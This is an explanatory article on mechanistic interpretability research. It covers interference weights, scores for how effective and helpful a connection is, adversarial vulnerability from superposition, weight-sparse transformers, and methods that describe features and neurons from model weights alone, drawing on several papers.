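|---|---|
| Token or position to output logit | 21.0 million |
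| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to output logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where a head attends | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The expanded model has over 100 times as many weights as the original but gives the same outputs if one adds back the transcoder's errors. The researchers did not attribute these errors to any virtual weight, so the scores below exclude them.

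The 331 million virtual weights all come from the model's original 2.9 million parameters, so no one can edit a virtual weight directly. Removing one has no equivalent in the original model, and the researchers can only run the expanded version without it.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let $a$ be the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit on a given input, and let $p$ be the model's output probabilities. Then

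$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right],$$

where the variance is taken over tokens, weighted by $p$, and the expectation is an average over text. This approximates how far the predictions would move if the weight were absent, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. If a weight raised every logit equally, the variance would be zero, which is right, because the probabilities would stay the same.

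For a weight $w$ that feeds a single logit $j$ from a source with activation $s$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right].$$

A connection's effectiveness depends on both the size of its weight and whether the source is active when the target token is plausible but not certain. Suppose the source has an activation of 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is 10,000 times as large.

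Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it makes them worse. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For a weight that feeds one logit, removing it changes the loss on a single prediction by

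$$\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + sw \cdot [\,j \text{ comes next}\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if token $j$ comes next and 0 otherwise. With $s = 1$, $w = 2$ and $p_j = 0.01$, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.009 when another token comes next and raises it by 1.99 when token $j$ does. The weight is therefore worth having if token $j$ comes next more than about once in 230 times. If $j$ never comes next, a positive weight can only do harm.

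Helpfulness is the more direct test of whether a connection is interference, but measuring it requires a lot of computation except for weights that feed the logits. The same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding the sign of its average effect takes a lot of text. The researchers used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness for every virtual weight and a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for random samples of them.

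### What the largest weights point to

The training data includes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, and the model has to predict its final token, "E", after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. By the formula above, this weight can only increase the loss. But its effect is tiny because the other paths make "utions" very unlikely. The weight's effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

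Ranking by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also upper-case continuations. Among the weights from "IN", the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the largest. Size therefore does little to distinguish the connections that matter.

This example is especially convincing because it involves only tokens and logits, which are the model's own inputs and outputs. A strange connection between two transcoder features could be an artifact of the transcoder.

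For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are useful. They connect the feature to the Chinese full stop and to the fragments that begin Chinese characters, and the most negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights connect to Arabic-script tokens and are either ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves these tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

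Large connections can also be misleading when their effects cancel. One feature fires on line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, which makes it look as if it fires at particular positions. These inputs arrive by two routes, one direct and one through attention, and almost cancel. Plotting one against the other gave a slope of -0.993. The largest remainder was only about 30% of the amount required for the feature to fire.

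The feature relies on attention to detect that the text is code. Attention gives similar support to line breaks and to other whitespace, such as indentation, but the direct connections from the other whitespace tokens are strongly negative, so those tokens need much more support before the feature fires. The weight from the line-break token is small, and an analyst who read only the large positive weights would miss how the feature works. The most effective weights, which are mainly the negative ones from whitespace, explain it.

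Both measures remove one weight at a time, so they can overstate the importance of inputs that cancel each other out. Removing one of the two position inputs would disturb the feature, even though removing both would change little.

### How many connections the model can lose

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had held out.

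| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38, so removing 85% of the connections undoes about 1.4% of the improvement from training. Removing the smallest weights first raises the loss much more, whatever fraction is removed. But even 50 million connections are 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, and keeping only 1% of the weights made the model perform much worse.

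In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, about 40% had negative average helpfulness, and 12.7% were dead, meaning that removing them never changed the loss. (Counts in an appendix imply 13.1% were dead.) A weight with almost no true effect can still have a positive or negative measured average because of random variation in the text, so these percentages don't show that half of the connections matter. Even so, weights with statistically significant positive helpfulness made up tens of percent of the sample.

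The positive values in the sample add up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones, so the harmful connections do little damage overall. In a smaller sample that included more of the extreme values, the most effective weights were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training evidently corrects connections with large effects and leaves many of the others uncorrected.

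Helpfulness is also concentrated, with 2.4% of the sampled weights accounting for 90% of the total positive helpfulness and 13.6% accounting for 99%. If the same holds for the whole model, about eight million connections, nearly three times the number of original parameters, account for most of the positive helpfulness. This estimate adds up the effects of removing weights separately, but removing many together could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum.

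The researchers had hoped that removing interference would leave a short list of connections to read, but the list was still long. They think the problem is the choice of units. For instance, if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, one connection between two such groups appears here as thousands of connections between individual tokens. Describing the connections between groups might be far shorter.

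### The same problem in larger models

Measuring every connection this way is impractical in a large model. Ten million features form about 100 trillion ordered pairs, and testing whether a connection helps means running the model without it. Researchers therefore rely on how often features are active together.

Turner and colleagues describe earlier work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Many virtual weights between the model's transcoder features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each weight connected never fired together. The earlier researchers suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. Some of the pairs may fire together on rarer text, and the upper limits for silent neurons also apply to pairs of features.

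Expected residual attribution (ERA) corrects a virtual weight for this. It multiplies the weight $V$ by the average activation of the source feature, $a_s$, counting only tokens on which the target feature is active:

$$\text{ERA} = V\,\mathbb{E}\left[a_s \cdot [\,a_t > 0\,]\right].$$

The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more influence to tokens on which the target's activation $a_t$ is high, and divides by the target's average activation:

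$$\text{TWERA} = V\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

The division matters for rare features. Suppose a virtual weight of 0.5 connects two features that are active only on the same tokens, one in every 100,000, where the source's activation is 2 and the target's is 1. ERA is then 0.00001, which would put the connection near the bottom of any list ranked by ERA. TWERA is 1, because it measures the connection's strength when the target is active, however rarely that happens.

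Both corrections give zero when the two features never fire together. Zero is correct if the connection does nothing, but wrong if it inhibits the target, since a strong negative weight can keep the target from firing whenever the source fires. Effectiveness avoids this problem in the small transformer by calculating what the target's activation would have been without the weight.

In Arora and colleagues' toy network, where the wanted weights are known, their trained ranking and a gradient-based method identified those weights far better than ERA, TWERA or the raw weights did. In the small transformer, effectiveness gives similar results to a version of expected attribution. Turner and colleagues doubt that a more precise score would help much, because so many of the connections are slightly helpful.

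### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap between features, described so far as noise that the network tolerates, can also be useful because real features are correlated. They trained a network of the same design as the toy model to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. The network placed words that occur together in similar directions. "December" therefore contributes to the output for "Christmas", which is useful when both words are in the passage. When all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

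The benefit was large for the word "Beatles". The network barely reproduced it when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages containing it, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction 81% of the time. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU usually kept the output for "Beatles" at zero.

Whether this objection counts against the idea of interference weights depends on the definition. An ideal copying network would not have a connection from "December" to "Christmas", so the connection is interference under the first definition, even though it helps. It is not interference under Turner and colleagues' definition, because removing it would increase the loss. The objection is therefore a good reason to judge connections by their effect on the loss rather than by their distance from an ideal.

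In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) make a similar distinction for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their measure combines the overlap between two features with how the features are used. It separates helpful from harmful interference, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. In their experiments, SAEs with restricted designs reduced overlap mainly among features that were active together. This fits the toy model with two separate sets of features, where the largest unwanted weights joined features that were never active together.

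A connection that reflects a helpful correlation in the data can still mislead where that correlation doesn't hold. For example, in text about December in a place where nobody celebrates Christmas, the connection between December and Christmas adds a false signal.

### Inputs outside the training data

Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over text like the training data, so a connection can score zero on both and still matter on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

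Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea. When a network reads feature $j$ from an activation vector, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. On natural inputs most of the $a_i$ are zero, so the sum stays small. An attacker can choose combinations of features that natural data never contain.

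They built small classifiers with more classes than dimensions and calculated, from the weights alone, which small change to an input would do the most to turn one class into another. A standard search for successful attacks then found changes that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. They had therefore used the weights to predict how the classifiers would fail on inputs that nobody had tried, which they could not have done by averaging over ordinary data.

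The same mechanism may explain why an attack on one network often works on another. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly. Image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer also showed the predicted pattern. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not conclude that it is the only cause.

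*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that a negative bias, a network's usual defence against interference, works only while the total interference stays below the threshold. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.05 and an attacker activates each at 0.1, each one adds only 0.005. Together they add 0.5, which is more than a bias of -0.3 can cancel.

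An attacker who can only choose words has less freedom than one who can adjust every pixel of an image, so the effect may be weaker in language models. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and say the assumption needs serious scrutiny. Ignoring these weights seems reasonable if an auditor wants to know what a model has learned to do, but much less safe if the auditor wants to know what somebody could make it do, because the idle connections are part of the network the attacker is using.

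### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model with few connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how weight-sparse transformers do this. The method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain.

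Making the write and read vectors sparse should also remove many interference weights. Suppose a write vector and a read vector each have 10 non-zero entries out of 1,000, in random positions. About 90% of such pairs have no non-zero positions in common, so their virtual weight is exactly zero, whereas two dense vectors almost always have a non-zero virtual weight.

At a given size, sparser models are easier to interpret but less capable. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but according to the review, nobody has yet kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training sparse models also takes much more computation than ordinary training. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which the small, readable circuits extracted from sparse models were sometimes unfaithful to what the models compute.

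Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one can predict when a single weight matters. They tested non-zero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two ordinary (dense) models. For each weight, they ran the model with and without it and collected the places in the text where the predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short code rules for recognising such places.

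To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where rule $f$ applies, then the rule's recovery is

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only where the rule applies. The test also included the opposite rule, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if some rule recovered at least 75% of its effect, the opposite rule recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest version required a weight's average score over ten fresh samples of text to meet the threshold reliably.

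| Model | Text used to write the rule | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The successful rules can be very clear. One weight in the code model matters almost exclusively at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that appears to detect numbers has nine non-zero incoming weights, with separate rules for when they matter, such as on one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

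The test suggests that reading single weights is nearly hopeless in dense models. Part of the gap between dense and sparse models may come from measurement, because removing one weight from a dense model often changes the loss too little to measure reliably. But the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with similar effects on the loss.

Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say most parameters in sparse models have an explanation, which is true mainly because about 98% to 99% of them are zero. But the rules could only refer to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning would fail even if it had a simple role. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

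The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. The fresh samples also came from the same kind of text as the first one, so a rule that passes is good evidence about ordinary inputs but doesn't rule out an effect on other kinds of input.

### Decomposing the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for better units within a model's weights without changing the model. To tie these units to the activations, Cao and colleagues train a sparse set of features for the residual stream, and each feature also switches on one unit of the weight matrix. The features have to reconstruct the activations, and the units they switch on have to reproduce the matrix's output.

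If the pieces are real units of the computation, removing a few of them should change one thing and leave the rest alone. To test this, Cao and colleagues chose features from a separately trained SAE. For each feature, they removed the pieces with the strongest estimated effect on it and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in all the others. In Qwen-3-8B, this ratio was 6.7 times as high as for randomly chosen pieces. For pieces found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was 0.9 times as high, no better than random.

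The ratio itself was only 0.053, however, so these edits were far from precise. On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary transcoder used as a decomposition did better than Cao and colleagues' main method, reaching 4.3 times the random level compared with 2.7 times.

New units don't remove interference by themselves. The pieces still interact through the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to include interference too. Olah and colleagues also point out that a single weight can double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A decomposition may then find one piece where an uncompressed network would need two. If the directions overlap only partly, the features share only part of a weight, and it is unclear what the pieces should be.

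Cao and colleagues' score for the link between two pieces corrects for idle connections in much the same way as ERA. It can still be high for a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions", since the source may be active wherever the target is. That connection is useless because the rest of the model rules out "utions", and a score based only on two pieces being active together can't detect this.

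## Descriptions written from the weights alone

Researchers have written descriptions of features and neurons from the weights alone, such as "fires on the word 'all'", and then run the model to check whether the descriptions are correct.

### Finding tokens that should activate a feature

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method for transcoder features, and applies it to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each feature, WeightLens uses two ways to look for tokens that should make it fire. The direct way multiplies the feature's read vector by the model's input embeddings, the vectors that tokens start out with. The indirect way calculates the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. If an earlier feature has an unusually strong connection to the later one, its tokens become candidates for the later feature too.

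In Gemma and Llama, a token counts only if its score is at least 4.5 standard deviations from the average, and an earlier feature counts only if its virtual weight is at least 3 standard deviations from the average. Many of these candidates will still be noise. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens and about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer would pass by chance for each feature being described. Real scores also include interference weights.

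The researchers therefore run the model on each candidate token by itself and keep only the tokens that activate the feature. This left at least one token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The other features get no description of their inputs.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these descriptions with two sets that language models had written from strongly activating texts. One set came from the public database Neuronpedia and the other from a method called MaxAct\*. They used four scores:

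- **Clarity:** whether the feature fires more strongly on texts that a language model writes to fit the description than on ordinary text.
- **Responsiveness:** whether it fires more strongly on real texts that fit the description.
- **Purity:** whether the texts on which it fires mostly fit the description.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

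The table gives averages over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B that they tested.

| | WeightLens | MaxAct\* | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens scores well above the other methods on clarity, partly because its descriptions are lists of tokens that have already activated the feature once, and a language model can easily write sentences containing them. Its lower purity means that the features also fire on things the lists leave out. Faithfulness is close to zero for every method, so none of the descriptions helps much in predicting how a feature affects the output. The researchers think this is because the model is redundant and a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect.

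The comparison is also skewed towards easy features, because WeightLens gives no description of a feature without a surviving token, so these features can't be scored. Neuronpedia's descriptions are worse for those features too.

The researchers also tried adding the tokens that each feature's write vector promotes. This lowered average clarity from 0.63 to 0.56. Running the model on a single token can't filter out bad output tokens, because it only tests what makes the feature fire.

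### A real connection and a missed one

Gemma's feature L20F8684 (feature 8,684 in layer 20) fires on forms of the word "all", but its direct connections to the vocabulary don't show this. The tokens with the strongest connections are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates the feature when the model reads it.

Its connections to earlier features are much more informative. One of the strongest comes from L18F8684, two layers earlier, whose read vector aligns best with "All", "all" and "ALL". This suggests that L18F8684 detects the word and passes the signal on.

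To check this, the researchers ran the model on "The team completed all" and calculated how much each token and earlier feature contributed to the activation. L18F8684 contributed 8.03 to the later feature, so the connection was real. L18F8684 received 60.67 from the token "all" and at most 8.39 from any other source.

The token "all" made the largest contribution to L20F8684, 8.91, although it was not among the tokens with the strongest direct connections. One likely reason is that the contribution calculation includes paths through attention heads, which the product of read vector and embedding leaves out. Earlier layers have also added a great deal to the residual stream by layer 20, so a token's original embedding may be a poor guide to what the feature receives.

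This is one feature on one prompt, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee that the connection is active in every context. They also give an example where WeightLens fails. L3F9607 fires on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and on the word "receptor". WeightLens finds "receptor" and confirms it. It also finds a strong connection from an earlier feature that fires on "plots" and "plotted", which makes sense for plotting code. But neither word activates L3F9607 by itself, so the method discards both. Its description is correct about "receptor" but leaves out the plotting code.

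Testing a token by itself can also give a false positive, because a token that activates a feature at the start of a text might not activate it in the middle of a sentence. The same caveat applies to the one-token prompts that revived dead features.

### Features that promote tokens and features that steer attention

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They use vocabulary projection to find the ten tokens that each feature promotes most. They count a feature as semantic if these tokens are spelled alike, the model's embeddings of them are similar, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

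They also measure how a feature could affect attention in the next layer. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys match the query better. Liu and Deng multiply each feature's write vector by the head's query and key matrices. They then simulate how each feature, used as a query, would divide its attention among all features used as keys.

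The paper calls a feature a query specialist if it gives over 95% of its attention to ten others in at least one head. It calls a feature a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it over 25% of their attention on average.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Query specialist | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hub | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

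By this measure, about a quarter of the features directly promote a coherent set of tokens, but the figure depends heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test. The share passing all three would be 12.5% if the tests were independent and 50% if they were perfectly correlated. In the Gemma models, the semantic share rises to about 50% with looser cut-offs at the 25th percentile and falls to 10% with stricter ones at the 75th. The measures have no natural gap at which to set a cut-off.

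The cut-offs have much less effect on how the share varies from layer to layer. In Gemma, the share is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama, it rises from nearly zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last.

To test whether semantic features affect the output, Liu and Deng removed 100 of them per layer, one at a time, using the text that activated each one most. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature active at the same place changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

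This supports the predictions from the weights, but the comparison favors the semantic feature. It measures the change in that feature's own top token, which the other feature has no particular reason to affect. The two write vectors had similar lengths, but the researchers did not match the activations. The semantic feature was at its strongest on that text, while the other one happened to be active. Semantic features also had much larger effects on the model's predictions as a whole, which avoids the problem of measuring only one token but not the difference in activations.

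Similar experiments support the attention results. Removing a query specialist typically changed the relevant head's attention about 100 times as much as removing a comparable feature did. For key hubs the factor was 9 to 37, but the absolute effects were small. Removing a hub changed the average attention from later tokens by a median of at most 0.3 percentage points.

The function of many of the remaining features is still unclear. The shares in the table can't be added, because a feature can be both semantic and a query specialist. Being a query specialist shows that a feature can direct attention, but not what the attention is for. The simulated competition includes all 16,384 or more features at once, whereas only a small fraction are active on a real text.

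A feature outside all three groups might act through the next MLP layer, the information that attention heads copy, or later layers. It might also promote a sensible set of tokens that fails the spelling test, such as the names of different countries. Or it might be an artifact of the SAE. The weights examined here are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Splitting one neuron into many directions

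A neuron that responds to several concepts may have no coherent list of top tokens, even if each concept would have one on its own. The method ROTATE, from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tries to separate the concepts by searching for directions close to the neuron's weight vector that have high kurtosis in vocabulary space.

Kurtosis measures how far the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. For a vector's effects on the logits, written $z$, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

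$$\operatorname{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3.$$

Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero. If a vector raises the logits of ten tokens by 1 and leaves 99,990 others unchanged, its kurtosis is about 10,000. High kurtosis means the vector acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest.

The concept vectors from the unlearning benchmark have high kurtosis. The median vector ranks at the 90th percentile among random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. This is expected because the benchmark selected vectors with unusually clean lists of top tokens. High kurtosis doesn't guarantee a meaningful concept. The search often ended at poorly trained tokens whose vectors have extreme lengths, so the researchers exclude known tokens of this kind.

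To find a direction $v$, which they call a vocabulary channel, they reflect the weight vector $w$ and adjust the reflection to minimise

$$1 - \cos(v, w) - \lambda \log(1 + \operatorname{Kurt}(z)),$$

where $z$ now lists the effects of $v$ on the logits and $\lambda$ is a constant. The first part of the formula keeps $v$ close to $w$, and the last part rewards high kurtosis. They then hide the tokens on which $v$ acts most strongly and repeat the search, which makes the next channel focus on other tokens. They do this 50 times per weight vector. Repeating the whole procedure from different random starting points gave very similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

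A reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length, so only the cosine term ties a channel to the neuron, and that tie can be weak. In a check on 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the 200 tokens that the neuron's own weight vector promotes most. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. The researchers take this as evidence that channels reveal tokens that ordinary vocabulary projection misses. But random tokens would have about the same median rank, so whether the channels describe the neuron depends on how well they predict its activations.

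For these tests, a language model described each channel from its top tokens and from texts that strongly activated it. The descriptions therefore depend partly on activations, even though the directions come from the weights alone.

The first test measures faithfulness. A language model wrote 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the first set. The second test measures how much of the neuron's activity the channels cover. The researchers found the 1,000 inputs that activated the neuron most among two million tokens, took 100 of them, and identified the channel best aligned with each. A language model then had to choose that channel's description from a list that also contained four descriptions from other neurons.

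The table compares ROTATE with the better of two SAE-based methods, which use the SAE features best aligned with the neuron as its parts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful channels, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Faithful features, SAE | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
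| Inputs matched, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Inputs matched, SAE | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The channels clearly contain information about when neurons fire. But they cover fewer inputs than the 49% to 60% the judge matched, because some of its correct choices are lucky guesses. If the judge guesses whenever no description fits, the channels cover about 36% to 50% of the inputs. These inputs also include only the strongest activations, from the top 0.05% of tokens. In layer 8 of Llama, the judge matched only 36% of inputs. ROTATE also had more chances to include a good match than the SAE-based methods, because it had 50 channels per neuron and they had only 15 features.

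The researchers then combined 50 channel descriptions, 25 from each of a gated neuron's two read vectors, into an overall description of the neuron. For 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared the overall descriptions with two activation-based alternatives. They gave a language model a text that activated the neuron and asked it which description explained the text better.

On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with MaxAct++, a method that scores many candidate descriptions and keeps the best. On the 100 strongest texts from the same collection, ROTATE roughly tied with the other method, which combines 20 strongly activating texts with vocabulary projection. This makes sense because descriptions based on the strongest activations should be most accurate on those texts and may miss what activates the neuron less strongly.

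It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the weights. Each channel description can draw on up to five activating texts, so a ROTATE description may reflect as many as 250, compared with 20 for the method it tied with. Isolating the weights' contribution would require giving both methods the same number of texts, spread over the same range of activations.

ROTATE also can't find anything that doesn't align with the vocabulary, so it would miss neurons that track a token's position and the role of the GPT-2 neuron that evens out the model's probabilities through the final normalisation step.

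### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by how closely each neuron's two read vectors align with its write vector, with a cut-off of 0.5. They can therefore classify every neuron without deciding what any vector means. One read vector, the gate, passes through the nonlinear function and largely controls whether the neuron is active.

| Class | Cosine of write vector with ungated read vector | Size of its cosine with gate vector | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
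|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below -0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below -0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between -0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Between -0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it to the residual stream, while a depletion neuron detects a direction and reduces it. Conditional enrichment and depletion neurons do this only when the gate detects a different direction. A proportional change neuron detects a direction with its gate and strengthens or weakens it, depending on the ungated read vector. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that differs from both of its read vectors.

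In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, neurons in the early and middle layers tend towards enrichment and those in the last layers towards depletion. They suggest that the earlier neurons add related information about a concept (for example, adding "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland) and the later ones remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction. They have not yet tested this by ablation.

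They compared the classes with the activations of one OLMo neuron from each class over 20 million tokens. The conditional enrichment neuron behaved as its weights suggest. Its write vector and both read vectors point towards "well", and it fired most strongly on "Oh" in a text that continued with ", well".

The depletion neuron was harder to predict. Its write vector and both read vectors lie roughly along the direction for "again", and its class implies that it weakens any signal along that direction. But when "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once", the neuron sometimes made it more likely, because a slightly negative gate value reversed the sign of the neuron's contribution.

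The orthogonal output neuron's two read vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of -0.03, but they respond to the same concept. "Here" is among the top tokens of both, and they seem to detect different aspects of a place word such as "here" or "therein". Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. The neuron promotes "there", and it fired most strongly on "here or", where the next word was "there".

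Double checking makes a neuron more selective. If both read vectors were (1,0), the neuron would have a positive activation on half of the plane. With read vectors (1,0) and (0,1), a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which is true on only a quarter of the plane. This may be why most gated neurons have nearly perpendicular read vectors. But unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular too, so the cosine can't distinguish a neuron that checks one concept twice from one that combines two different concepts. Telling them apart requires looking at the tokens or the activations.

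Small differences near the cut-off can also change a neuron's class here. The conditional depletion neuron in the case studies has a cosine of -0.4992 between its gate and write vectors. At -0.5008, it would have been in the unconditional class. The researchers also chose neurons with especially clear vocabulary projections, all from the last layers, so the classes may be harder to interpret for other neurons.

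### Why context is harder than single tokens

A token enters the residual stream as a fixed vector, whatever the surrounding text. If a feature responds to that vector, the analyst can see the connection in the weights and confirm it by running the model on one token. Testing every token in Gemma's vocabulary would take 256,000 runs. Testing every ordered pair would take 66 billion, and testing every sequence of three would take about 17 quadrillion.

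Weights can narrow this search only so far, because attention depends on the text. An earlier token $s$ contributes to a feature at token $t$ through an attention head by

$$A_{ts}\,(r \cdot M x_s),$$

where $r$ is the feature's read vector, $M$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies, $x_s$ is the residual stream at the earlier token, and $A_{ts}$ is the share of attention that $t$ gives to $s$. The weights fix $r$ and $M$. But $x_s$ already contains information from other tokens in all but the first layer, and $A_{ts}$ depends on everything the head could attend to. A connection can therefore be strong in the weights and matter only in particular sentences, like the one between "plots" and the matplotlib feature.

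The vocabulary is also most useful near the two ends of the network, because early features are close to the input embeddings and late features are close to the output matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that features whose read vectors match coherent sets of input tokens are common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. WeightLens also describes fewer features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not in those of GPT-2. In layer 12 of Gemma, most features respond to very specific patterns in context, and few have a token that activates them reliably.

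Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. They run the model on real text and calculate which earlier tokens contributed to a feature's activation through attention. They hide the rest of the text, group examples with the same contributing features and heads, and have a language model describe each group.

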